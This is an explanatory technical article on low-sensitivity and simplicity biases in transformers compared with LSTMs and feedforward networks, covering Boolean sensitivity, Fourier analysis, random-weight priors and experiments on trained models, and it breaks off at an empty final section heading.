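# Simplicity and low-sensitivity biases in transformers and language models

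## What sensitivity is, and how it differs from other measures of simplicity

Transformers are the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. Transformers trained on small artificial tasks tend to compute functions whose output rarely changes when one symbol of the input changes. This tendency, called low-sensitivity bias, is one kind of simplicity bias, the broader tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when many functions would fit the training data equally well. There are several ways to measure simplicity, and even quite ordinary functions can be simple by one measure and complex by another. Sensitivity is a practical measure because researchers can compute it, or at least estimate it. Another measure is the length of the shortest program that produces a function, but no general method exists for finding it.

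The usual example is parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained networks on strings of 40 bits. Transformers struggled to learn the parity of all 40 bits, but they learned the task when only 4 bits counted and they had to work out which 4 from the examples. LSTMs, an older kind of network, learned the parity of all 40 bits but struggled when only 4 counted.

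Transformers learn the parity of 4 hidden bits out of 40 more easily than the parity of all 40, even though the full parity takes one sentence to state and leaves no positions to find, while the 4 hidden positions must be found among 91,390 possible sets. The shortness of a rule therefore doesn't explain why a function is easy for a transformer to learn.

### How the networks read a string

A feedforward network takes the whole string at once, as a fixed list of n numbers. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, with a separate weight for each position, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The next layer does the same to the first layer's outputs.

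An LSTM (long short-term memory, a recurrent network) reads the string from left to right and updates a fixed-size internal state after each symbol. It computes its answer from the last state. This suits parity well, because the state needs to hold only one bit, which records whether the count so far is odd or even.

A transformer turns each symbol into a vector, adds another vector that encodes the symbol's position, and processes all positions in parallel. In each layer, attention computes a weighted average of the vectors across the string for every position, using positive weights that add up to one and depend on the vectors themselves. The result goes through a small feedforward network. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) analyses a version in which layer norm then rescales each vector to a standard size, and the network reads its answer off the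 final position after the last layer. The number of layers does not depend on the string's length n, so in a single pass a transformer has no running state to update n times. Information from distant positions arrives through averages, and in an equally weighted average over n positions, one bit has a weight of 1/n.

### Counting the flips that matter

A Boolean function f assigns one of two labels to every string x of n bits. Take a string, flip its first bit and see whether the label changes. Put the bit back, flip the second, and so on to the end. The number of flips that change the label is the sensitivity of f at x:

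s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x⊕i)

Here x⊕i stands for x with bit i flipped. The mean over all 2ⁿ strings is the average sensitivity:

as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σₓ s(f, x)

Average sensitivity, as(f), ranges from 0, for a function that always gives the same label, to n. Bhattamishra and colleagues divide it by n to compare strings of different lengths. The normalised sensitivity, as(f)/n, is the probability that the label changes when a randomly chosen bit of a random string is flipped. It can therefore be estimated by sampling when there are too many strings to enumerate. For inputs longer than 10 bits, they estimated each network's sensitivity from 10,000 random strings.

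For networks that output real numbers instead of labels, Hahn and Rofin replace the count with ¼ · Σᵢ |f(x) − f(x⊕i)|². If the labels are +1 and −1, each changed label contributes ¼ · 2² = 1, so the two definitions agree on Boolean functions.

The table below gives each function's sensitivity at each of the eight three-bit strings. AND gives 1 only when all three bits are 1, "copy" returns the first bit, and majority gives 1 when ones outnumber zeros.

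| Input | AND | Copy | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Normalised | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the majority column, the sensitivity at 011 is 2 because flipping either 1 leaves a single 1 and changes the label, while flipping the 0 gives 111, which still has a majority of 1s. At 111, the sensitivity is 0 because no single flip changes the majority.

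Average sensitivity can hide how much sensitivity varies from string to string. On three-bit inputs, copy has sensitivity 1 everywhere, while AND has sensitivity 0 at half of the strings and the maximum of 3 at one of them. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) therefore use what they call the sensitivity profile, which counts how many strings have sensitivity 0, how many have 1, and so on up to n. The profile can distinguish functions with similar averages. Copy, like parity, has no strings with sensitivity 0, while AND has four and majority has two.

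### How sensitivity grows with length

These functions differ little in average sensitivity at three bits but greatly at forty. Parity's average sensitivity equals the input length n, so it reaches 40, while copy's stays at 1. AND has average sensitivity n · 2^(1−n), which at 40 bits is less than one ten-billionth, because almost every string contains several zeros, so flipping one bit cannot make it all ones.

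Majority lies in between. A flip can change the label only if the ones and zeros are nearly balanced. The share of strings that close to balance is of order 1/√n, and about half of the n flips change the label of each, so the average sensitivity is of order √n. O'Donnell (2021) gives the constant, which makes the average roughly √(2/π) · √n, or 0.8√n. At 40 bits, about a quarter of all strings have sensitivity 20 or 21 and the rest have sensitivity 0, so the average is about 5. (Hahn and Rofin put the sensitivity of majority at a balanced string at n, which is too high. Kövér and colleagues calculate the exact maximum as n/2 rounded down, plus one.) Majority is monotone, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 never turns the label from 1 to 0, and according to Bun (2022), in *Influence and Stability*, no monotone function has a larger average sensitivity.

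A k-sparse function, also called a junta, depends on at most k of the n positions. Flipping any other position doesn't change the output, so the function's average sensitivity is at most k regardless of n. Sparse parity, the parity of k fixed positions, has sensitivity exactly k at every string. For the two tasks from the opening, the parity of 4 bits out of 40 has average sensitivity 4 and normalised sensitivity 0.1, while full parity has 40 and 1.

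For a baseline, suppose a fair coin toss decides the label of each of the 2ⁿ strings. Two strings that differ in one bit then get different labels half the time, so the average sensitivity is close to n/2, or 20 at 40 bits. For long strings, nearly all of the 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions on n bits have an average sensitivity close to this value. Full parity is thus about twice as sensitive as a typical function, and majority at 40 bits is about a quarter as sensitive.

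### The Fourier formula

Much of the theory uses a second formula for average sensitivity. Write the two values of a bit as +1 and −1, and the two labels likewise. Every Boolean function then equals exactly one polynomial in which no variable appears squared. O’Donnell uses majority on three bits as a running example:

maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

For the input (1, 1, −1) this gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, as it should. Each product of variables is itself a parity function, because a product of plus and minus ones is negative exactly when an odd number of its factors are. So the polynomial writes f as a weighted sum of parities, one for each set S of positions. The weight c(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S, and for a Boolean function the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1. With |S| for the number of positions in S, the identity is:

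as(f) = Σ |S| · c(S)², summed over all sets S

The proof considers one bit at a time. Flipping bit i changes the sign of every product that contains xᵢ and leaves the others unchanged, so (f(x) − f(x⊕i))/2 is the sum of the polynomial's terms that contain xᵢ. This quantity is +1 or −1 where the flip changes the label and 0 where it does not, so the mean of its square is the fraction of strings at which flipping bit i changes the label. Because different parities are uncorrelated over random strings, that mean also equals the sum of c(S)² over the sets S that contain i. Summing over all i gives the average sensitivity on one side and the sum of |S|c(S)² over all sets S on the other, since each set is counted once for each of its members.

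For three-bit majority, the single variables contribute 3 × 1 × ¼ = 0.75 and the triple product contributes 3 × ¼ = 0.75. The total is 1.5, the value in the table.

The formula also lets us read average sensitivity as the average size of the parities that make up a function. Bun describes this as a random draw in which each set S has probability c(S)² and the expected size of the drawn set is as(f). Full parity puts all its weight on the set of all n positions, while copy puts it all on a single position.

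### What sensitivity does not measure

Sparse functions, which depend on only a few of their input bits, have low sensitivity, but some low-sensitivity functions are not sparse. Majority depends on all n input bits, yet its normalised sensitivity is only about 0.8/√n, which shrinks as strings get longer. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite a partial converse, Friedgut's junta theorem, by which a sparse function can approximate a function of low average sensitivity. The theorem is useful only where average sensitivity stays bounded as n grows, and majority's does not. A network could therefore have a low-sensitivity bias without being especially good at picking out a few relevant positions, so the evidence for each needs separate treatment.

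The degree of a function is the size of the largest set S with a non-zero Fourier coefficient. Average sensitivity is the mean set size weighted by the squared coefficients, so it can never exceed the degree, but it can be much lower. On three bits, AND has coefficients of size ¾ on the empty set and ¼ on each of the seven other sets. Its degree is 3, the same as parity's, but its average sensitivity is (3·1 + 3·2 + 1·3)/16 = 0.75. On 40 bits, AND has degree 40 and an average sensitivity close to zero. Hahn and Rofin chose squared differences in their definition partly so that results on average sensitivity would also apply to how a function's Fourier weight is spread across degrees, which is the quantity behind reports of a "low-degree bias" in transformers.

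Description length, the length of the shortest program that produces a function, is the measure that differs most clearly from sensitivity. A very short program, or an automaton with two states, can compute full parity, yet no function is more sensitive. Bhattamishra and colleagues remark that low-sensitivity functions have low Kolmogorov complexity (the ideal form of description length) and that the converse can fail. The first claim holds only relative to the enormous complexity of a typical function. For example, a function could label every 40-bit string 0 except for one in a thousand, chosen at random, which it labels 1. Its average sensitivity is about 0.08, less than a tenth of that of a function that copies one bit. Listing the exceptions still takes some 12 billion bits, which is about 1 per cent of what a random function needs but far more than any rule a person would call simple.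 Work on whether pretrained language models favour compressible sequences measures simplicity by description length, so its findings do not bear directly on sensitivity.

None of these measures reflects how hard a function is to find. The parity of 4 hidden bits has low sensitivity, low degree, few relevant positions and a short description, but it is still hard to learn. Known bounds, cited by Bhattamishra and colleagues, show that gradient-based methods need at least n^Ω(k) steps, so the exponent grows with the number k of relevant bits. Parity is hard because partial knowledge doesn't improve accuracy. A learner that has found three of the four positions and predicts their parity is right exactly half the time, because different parities are uncorrelated. In majority, each bit agrees with the answer somewhat more than half the time, so a learner can improve gradually. Three-bit majority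 and three-bit parity both depend on all their bits, but only majority has weight on single variables.

Sharpness and block sensitivity are two related measures. Sharpness is how much the training loss rises after a small change to a trained network's weights. It depends on the weights and not only on the function they compute, so two networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. Block sensitivity counts changes to whole groups of symbols, which suits natural language better than changing one word at a time.

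### What "bias" can mean

The claim that transformers are biased towards low sensitivity can be about what they can compute, what they compute with random weights, or what they learn in training. The literature has results of each kind, and one of these claims can be true when another is false.

Expressivity is a matter of ability: whether any setting of a network's weights computes a given function. A large enough feedforward network can compute any Boolean function, though the obvious construction needs a size exponential in n. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a single-layer transformer cannot reach an average sensitivity much above √n and therefore cannot compute parity, but that two layers can. Such results depend on how the theorist idealises the network. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson,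 2026) compares sensitivity with six other formal theories of what is easy or hard for transformers. Some of those theories assume that attention picks out particular positions instead of averaging, and predict that majority is hard, but the transformers trained for the paper succeeded on it.

A claim about random weights concerns the function an untrained network computes when its weights are drawn from some distribution. If every Boolean function were equally likely, the normalised sensitivity would cluster around ½, so a cluster well below ½ shows a bias in the architecture together with the distribution of weights. Kövér and colleagues make a similar check with the sensitivity profile. In a function made by coin tosses, a string has sensitivity 0 only if all n of its neighbours share its label, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of such strings among all 2ⁿ is therefore one,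 and about 37 per cent of random functions have none. Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights has such strings with probability 1 once the input is long enough, which the abundance of low-sensitivity functions alone cannot explain.

Training adds an optimiser, a data set and a particular input length, and any of them can change the result. Kövér and colleagues call functions without sensitivity-0 strings, such as sparse parity and even copying one bit, "provably unlearnable". Their proof applies to randomly drawn weights and sufficiently long strings. It does not contradict their own experiments, in which transformers reliably learned to copy the first bit at moderate lengths.

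Bhattamishra and colleagues connect their results on random weights to training by citing earlier evidence from a range of architectures and data sets. In that evidence, the chance that training ends at a given function is close to the chance that random weights produce it, given that they fit the data. If so, a bias in the functions that random weights produce should persist after training. The argument is approximate, and they rely on it only lightly. In their list of clarifications, they say that the low-sensitivity bias may be related to transformers' success on sparse parity but does not directly explain it, and that they do not know why LSTMs overfit on the same task.

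## What transformers compute before training

A network with randomly drawn weights computes some function. We can estimate P(f), the probability that this function is f, by drawing the weights many times and counting how often f appears. This distribution over functions is called the prior because it describes the network before it has seen any data. Real networks are very far from having a uniform prior, which would give each of the 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions on n bits the same P(f).

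Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled a small feedforward network with 7 input bits and two hidden layers of 40 units. There are 128 strings of 7 bits and therefore 2¹²⁸ functions, almost all of which the network can express. In samples of up to ten billion weight settings, a few functions came up again and again. The function of rank r had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one took about 1 per cent of the draws. An even spread would give it about 3 in 10³⁹. (Their estimate that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude extrapolates this pattern far beyond what ten billion draws can show.)

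The common functions had truth tables that compress well, and they tended to have short Boolean expressions and low scores on two measures related to sensitivity. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory on the probability of a function f, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) approximates the description length of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound implies that if some functions are much more likely than others, the likely ones have short descriptions, but it does not prove that such a bias exists.

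### From random draws to training

Nobody trains a network by drawing weights until some of them fit the data. The argument that the prior nevertheless predicts the result of training runs as follows:

1. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones.
2. If we keep only the draws that fit the training data, the odds among the remaining functions do not change. A function that was a thousand times likelier than another is still a thousand times likelier.
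3. Gradient descent, started from many random points, ends at each fitting function about as often as this filtered sampling would.
4. Training therefore usually ends at a simple function.

The claim about filtering follows from Bayes' rule, but the claim about gradient descent needs evidence. For a training set S, the filtered probability (the posterior) of f is P(f)/P(S) if f agrees with S and 0 otherwise, and P(S) is the same for every f.

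Most of that evidence comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), in which Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment. They usually stopped training each network as soon as it classified all its training data correctly, then recorded how it labelled a fixed test set. They compared how often each labelling occurred with an estimate of its posterior probability. The two agreed well for feedforward networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, on data that included small images and film reviews, and with several variants of gradient descent. The posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the trained networks overwhelmingly produced labellings from the top of that range.

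This may not settle the matter. Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior with Gaussian processes, which match neural networks exactly only at infinite width. They note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who approximated finite-width networks by another method, found larger differences in performance between sampled and trained networks. Mingard and colleagues also define a function only by its outputs on the training and test inputs, so networks that differ only on other inputs count as the same function.

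They also discarded runs that failed to fit the training data. This matters a great deal for parity, because transformers have trouble fitting the parity of even 40 bits, and a comparison among successful runs cannot explain the failures. Valle Pérez and colleagues had a similar problem in their smaller test. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did not reach zero error, so they used two variants that did, and they concluded that the question needed much more work.

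It is also unclear why gradient descent should behave like a random sampler. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like a process known to sample from the posterior if the noise in its gradients were the same everywhere and equally strong in every direction. Real networks need not meet either condition. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes SGD with a constant step size as moving towards one optimum and then bouncing around near it, which differs from visiting every region that fits the data.

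I think the argument supports coarse predictions better than fine ones. When probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude, gradient descent could find functions a thousand times more often than the posterior predicts and still almost never find the least probable ones. But an error that large would make it unreliable to predict which of two fairly common functions training will find. Mingard and colleagues also report no results for transformers, so it is less certain that the argument applies to them.

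### Random transformers and random LSTMs

Bhattamishra and colleagues measured the prior for transformers directly. They compared transformers that read the whole string at once with LSTMs and two other recurrent networks. The strings ranged from 5 to 200 bits, and most of the main results used 20. They drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10, or from the uniform or normal version of Xavier initialisation, a common starting point for training that gives wider networks smaller weights. At a width of 256, the normal version has a standard deviation of 1/16, 160 times smaller than the first Gaussian's. They sampled between 75 and 1,000 networks for each configuration.

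With the two wide distributions, most transformers had a normalised sensitivity close to zero, while LSTMs were much more sensitive, though still below the ½ of a typical Boolean function. With Xavier initialisation, both architectures had low sensitivity, and transformers were only somewhat less sensitive than LSTMs.

Under uniform sampling, extra layers made both transformers and LSTMs more sensitive, but the sensitivity of 12-layer transformers was still concentrated at low values compared with that of one-layer LSTMs. Transformers became less sensitive as they got wider or the strings got longer. The sensitivity of LSTMs changed little with width and remained high even for 200-bit strings.

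Bhattamishra and colleagues also searched for parity itself, on strings of 5 bits. About 1 in 30,000 of 10 million small random LSTMs computed it, which is over 60,000 times the rate for functions chosen uniformly at random. None of 10 million random transformers did. Parity is probably at least a hundred times rarer in random transformers than in random LSTMs, because a search of this size would very likely have found it if transformers produced it as often as 1 in 3 million. The search was too small to show whether parity is rarer among transformers than among uniformly chosen functions, since 10 million of those would probably not include it either.

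Bhattamishra and colleagues point to the attention weights as a possible explanation. In their random transformers, attention behaved much as if it selected single positions instead of averaging over many. Transformers with that kind of attention can compute only functions that shallow circuits of AND and OR gates can, and such functions have low average sensitivity.

The large gap between transformers and LSTMs thus appears with weights that people do not normally start training from. If the prior at the start of training is what matters, the argument from random draws predicts only a modest difference between the two architectures.

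### Which components make a random network simple

Research on feedforward networks helps to explain why the size of the weights matters. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite a theoretical result by De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2019) that random feedforward networks favour simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that this preference depends on how the network is built. They drew random weights and evaluated each network on a regular grid of real-valued inputs. They then measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by the frequencies of its component waves, the order of the polynomials needed to build it, and how well it compresses.

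The most important choice was the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, virtually every random network was simple, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and 1, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output (or leaves it at zero), so doubling all the weights and biases of one layer rescales the result without changing its shape. With tanh, the same doubling brings the curve closer to a sudden step.

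Layer norm removed the effect of weight size on complexity, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying internal signals by one another raised complexity, while width had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network that favours no frequency over any other. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice.

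This fits the results for transformers and LSTMs fairly well. A standard transformer has layer norm and residual connections, while an LSTM uses tanh and multiplies signals together at every step, so large weights should make the LSTM more complex. The match is not exact, because attention also multiplies signals and frequency on a grid of real numbers differs from sensitivity to bit flips. Teney and colleagues do report that random transformers produce sequences of low complexity and that changing the architecture changes that complexity.

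They also point out that large activations, which occur in trained networks, have the same effect as large weights. The wide distributions may therefore be relevant to networks later in training, even though training does not start from them.

### Strings that no single flip can change

Sampling can cover only particular sizes and lengths. Kövér and colleagues prove a result about all sufficiently long strings. They consider a transformer with L layers and vectors of D numbers, fix its weights and let the string length n grow. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

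- The weights come from a uniform distribution over a bounded region, or from a sufficiently narrow Gaussian.
- The vectors for symbols and positions are fixed in advance.
- The output must clear a margin ξ. It counts as label 1 if it is at least ξ, as label 0 if it is at most −ξ, and as no answer in between.
- Layer norm divides each vector by its exact standard deviation. In practice, programmers add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and the theorem sets ε to 0.

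The proof is easier to follow starting with the case where ε is above zero. A flipped bit reaches the final position through averages over n positions, so its effect there is of order 1/n. Layer norm can amplify the effect, but only up to a limit set by ε. Changing the label from 0 to 1 requires the output to change by at least 2ξ, which no single flip can do once n is large enough. Every string then has sensitivity 0, so the network computes a constant function. This holds for all weights in the region, whether or not they are random.

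With ε at 0, the amplification has no fixed limit. If the numbers in a vector are almost equal, their standard deviation is almost zero, and dividing by it can magnify a tiny difference enormously. Kövér and colleagues show that random weights rarely allow this to happen:

1. Each layer adds a random bias vector just before layer norm. For the result to have a standard deviation below some small η, the bias must land in a thin tube around the line on which all D numbers are equal. The probability of this is at most of order η^(D−1), which is tiny when D is large.
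2. With high probability, no position in any layer falls into such a tube. The total amplification of a flipped bit then grows more slowly than n.
3. The original effect was of order 1/n, so the amplified effect still shrinks to zero and eventually falls below 2ξ. The flip cannot change the label.
4. The probability of an exception falls so quickly with n that the sum over all lengths is finite. By a standard result, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, exceptions then occur at only finitely many lengths.

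With probability 1, a random transformer has at least n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of sensitivity 0 for every sufficiently large string length n. Therefore, all weight settings except a set of zero volume fail to compute a function with fewer such strings once the strings are long enough.

"Sufficiently large" can mean very large. For a network with two layers and a width of 256, the formula gives about n^59, which exceeds the total number of n-bit strings until n passes 500, so the stated count cannot hold for shorter strings.

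Kövér and colleagues sampled 500 random transformers for each of four ways of drawing the weights, using strings of 100 bits. In every case, the vast majority of strings had sensitivity 0 or close to it. These networks had a small positive ε, so the experiments support the general claim that untrained transformers have low sensitivity, but do not test the theorem under its own assumptions.

Kövér and colleagues answer the objection that low-sensitivity functions are simply more numerous by noting that about 37 per cent of functions chosen uniformly at random have no string of sensitivity 0. The number of such strings is stronger evidence, since the chance that a random function has ten or more is about one in nine million. The theorem guarantees a number that grows without limit, provided the network is wide enough for its depth.

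### The case of the first bit

The function that copies the first bit, which Kövér and colleagues call FIRST, fits this theory poorly. The theorem puts it in the same class as parity, yet every transformer they trained on it learned it perfectly at 100 bits.

A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so if the first position scores 10 points higher than each of n others, it receives a share of e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + n). With 100 other positions, the share is 99.5 per cent. With a million, it is about 2 per cent. Bounded parameters limit the difference in scores, so the first bit's share must eventually shrink towards zero as the input grows, but it may become small only at lengths that nobody uses.

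Kövér and colleagues correctly argue that a function with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, but the theorem gives FIRST zero probability only in the limit of long strings. At 100 bits, a network that computes FIRST with some room above the margin will still compute it after a slight change to every weight. The weight settings that compute FIRST therefore have positive volume, and training can find them.

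The theorem therefore does not explain why FIRST is easy and parity hard at practical lengths. With a positive ε, as in networks used in practice, the limiting result is even less selective because it rules out every non-constant function, including majority, which transformers also learn well. Average sensitivity does distinguish FIRST from parity.

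## What trained transformers compute, compared with recurrent and feedforward networks

With the usual starting weights, transformers are only somewhat less sensitive than LSTMs, so a large difference would have to emerge in training. To look for one, Bhattamishra and colleagues drew 1,000 random 40-bit strings and labelled each by a coin toss. They trained transformers and LSTMs with similar numbers of parameters until the networks labelled all 1,000 strings correctly, and estimated the sensitivity after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They used 20 such data sets, with 100 runs of each architecture.

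The transformers and LSTMs both gradually became more sensitive during training, but the transformers ended with much lower sensitivity. A separate comparison of fully trained networks, with 15 data sets and 100 networks for each, gave the same result.

Coin-toss labels are useful here because they barely constrain a network's sensitivity. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits, and the data fix the labels of only 1,000. The training set almost certainly contains no two strings that are one flip apart, since the closest two of 1,000 random strings typically differ in about six bits. A network could fit the data by labelling every unseen string 0, for an average sensitivity below one ten-millionth. It could also compute parity everywhere except on the 500 or so training strings where parity gives the wrong label, for an average of almost 40. Nearly all the functions that fit have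 an average close to 20. A trained network's average sensitivity therefore depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser, and hardly at all on the data. The network's bias would be harder to judge on a real task such as majority, because any network that has learned majority has the sensitivity of majority, whatever its bias.

The rise during training is weaker evidence than the gap at the end, because sensitivity started low and could not fall much. The experiment also can't show that lower sensitivity leads to better predictions, because unseen strings have no correct label.

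There is some theory behind the order of learning. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that extremely wide transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention learn parities of few positions at least as fast as parities of many. The proof only covers comparisons where both numbers of positions are even or both are odd, and it does not compare transformers with other architectures.

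Transformers biased towards low sensitivity can still learn moderately sensitive functions. Kövér and colleagues found that sensitivity remains skewed towards low values after training, yet their transformers reliably learned the majority function, whose average sensitivity grows with string length.

### Replacing one token at a time

Images and sentences have no bits to flip. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore treat an input X as a sequence of T tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of words, and change one token at a time:

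S(Φ) = (1/T) · E[ number of positions τ for which Φ(X) ≠ Φ(X with token τ replaced by x) ]

Here Φ(X) is the label the network predicts for input X, and E is the average over inputs X from a data set and replacements x from a chosen distribution. If the inputs are all n-bit strings and the replacement is always the opposite bit, this quantity is the normalised sensitivity.

One artificial task tests whether low sensitivity just means relying on few kinds of token. Each sequence contains two clues to its label, and either is enough on its own. One clue is a special token, with one kind for each label. The other is a vote among common tokens, with many kinds for each label. In this task, the replacement token was drawn at random from the vocabulary.

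In one version, every sequence has three copies of the special token and the vote is 3 to 2. Replacing a single token can overturn the vote but cannot remove all three copies, so a network that uses the vote has a sensitivity of 0.29 and one that uses the special token has a sensitivity of 0. In another version, every sequence has one copy of the special token and the vote is 12 to 5, so a network that uses the vote has a sensitivity of 0 and one that uses the special token has a sensitivity of 0.034.

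Vasudeva and colleagues trained a single attention layer on each version, then tested it on sequences whose special tokens they had swapped for those of the opposite label. Accuracy fell to 0 in the first version, so the network had relied on the special token. Accuracy stayed high in the second, so the network had relied on the vote. In both versions, the network learned the less sensitive rule, even when that rule involved many kinds of token. Versions with other vocabulary sizes gave the same pattern.

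Another possible explanation is that the network simply learned the stronger signal. Attention averages over tokens, and in that average the special token outweighs the vote by three to one in the first version, while the vote outweighs the special token by seven to one in the second. A signal that remains when any one token is removed will usually be strong in an average too, so this test cannot easily separate the two explanations. The test also includes no other architecture, and its "few tokens" are few kinds of token, not few positions.

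### Images

For most of their tests on real data, Vasudeva and colleagues did not replace tokens at random. They reasoned that a bit flip is a small, local change, whereas a random patch or word may be nothing like the original. They instead added Gaussian noise to one patch, or to the vector that represents one piece of a word, and checked whether the prediction changed. (An exception was a test on handwritten digits, in which they replaced whole patches and found a transformer less sensitive than a feedforward network.)

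The table gives the sensitivities at the end of training. A ViT is a vision transformer. A CNN is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and ConvNext are CNNs. MRPC and QQP are collections of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the two sentences in each pair mean the same thing.

| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
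| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ViT-simple 0.0014, ViT-small 0.0050 | ResNet-18 0.0827, ConvMixer 0.0829, DenseNet-121 0.3673 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | ViT-small 0.0098 | CNN 0.0453, feedforward 0.0505 and 0.0559 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ViT-small 0.0147 | ResNet-18 0.0516 |
| ImageNet (photographs), pretrained | ViT/L-16 0.0191 | ConvNext 0.0342 |
| MRPC | RoBERTa 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP | RoBERTa 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

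The rows use different amounts of noise, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. On CIFAR-10, the more sensitive of the two transformers is about 1/16 as sensitive as the least sensitive of the other networks. The networks had similar accuracy on the training images, which matters because a network that always gave the same answer would have a sensitivity of 0.

ConvMixer cuts images into patches, as a ViT does, but uses convolutions instead of attention. It was about as sensitive as ResNet-18, so using patches is not enough to produce low sensitivity. Changing the ViT's depth or number of attention heads made little difference to its sensitivity, and training with Adam instead of plain SGD raised it only slightly.

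The gap in sensitivity depends heavily on the kind of noise. When Vasudeva and colleagues spread weaker noise over the whole CIFAR-10 image, ResNet-18 had a sensitivity of 0.0172 and ViT-small 0.0082, about a twofold difference, compared with 16-fold when they corrupted a single token (an image patch). They take this as a reason to prefer single-token noise, because it distinguishes transformers more clearly. That argument is circular if the aim is to measure how much the architectures differ. The transformer is less sensitive by both measures, but the 16-fold figure doesn't apply to noise in general.

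The gap is also under twofold for the large networks pretrained on ImageNet. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it is hard to tell whether the result is due to scale, the data or the choice of models.

### Text, and a result that points the other way

Vasudeva and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a transformer that reads the whole text at once, with LSTMs that had the same number of layers, training both from scratch on MRPC and QQP. The LSTMs were more sensitive than RoBERTa before training and throughout it, on both training and held-out data.

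Bhattamishra and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison and found no such gap. They trained small transformers and LSTMs to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using about 67,000 examples from SST (mostly short phrases and sentences) and 22,000 longer reviews from IMDB. They replaced each word ten times with a random word and recorded how often the predicted label changed and how much the predicted probabilities changed. On SST, they also added noise to the word vectors. Both architectures again became more sensitive during training, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. Bhattamishra and colleagues list this among the results that do not support their hypothesis.

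The type of perturbation may explain part of the disagreement. Vasudeva and colleagues normalised the word vectors, giving their entries a variance of about 1, and then added noise with a variance of 15. The noise was nearly four times as large as the signal, which is hardly a small, local change, although a variance of 4 gave similar results. A transformer's later layer norms shrink such large vectors back to standard size, while a standard LSTM has no such step. Some of the gap on MRPC and QQP may therefore come from layer norm and not from attention. Bhattamishra and colleagues saw no advantage for transformers when they replaced words with other real words, which does not produce outsized vectors in this way.

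The tasks also differ. One word, such as "awful", can decide whether a review is negative, and any network that does the task well has to respond to it. When the training data determine how sensitive the right answer is, the architecture matters less than it does with random labels. Real texts also vary in length, which could be another factor. When Bhattamishra and colleagues scattered irrelevant symbols through their bit strings to vary the length, transformers lost most of their advantage over LSTMs on sparse functions.

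Pretraining can also confound such comparisons. On SST, a pretrained RoBERTa was less sensitive and more accurate than either a transformer or an LSTM trained from scratch. If a pretrained transformer were compared with an LSTM trained from scratch, an effect of the pretraining data would therefore look like an effect of the architecture. Models with the same number of layers can also differ in size, and Bhattamishra and colleagues warn that other training settings might change their results.

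The random-label experiment is therefore the clearest evidence that transformers are less sensitive than LSTMs after training. The image results extend the comparison to feedforward and convolutional networks, but the evidence for text is mixed.

### Which tokens matter

Average sensitivity doesn't show which positions a network is most sensitive to. On both sets of sentence pairs, Vasudeva and colleagues found that LSTMs were more sensitive to changes near the end of the text, while RoBERTa was about equally sensitive to all positions. The main exception was a special token at the start, which RoBERTa uses to produce its answer. The LSTM result fits the way an LSTM reads, since information about early words has to last through many updates of its state.

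Not all transformers show this even spread. GPT-2, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, was more sensitive than RoBERTa but less sensitive than the LSTM, and it also responded more to recent tokens. Most large language models restrict attention in the same way, so they probably resemble GPT-2 more than RoBERTa in this respect.

### Changing the bias by design

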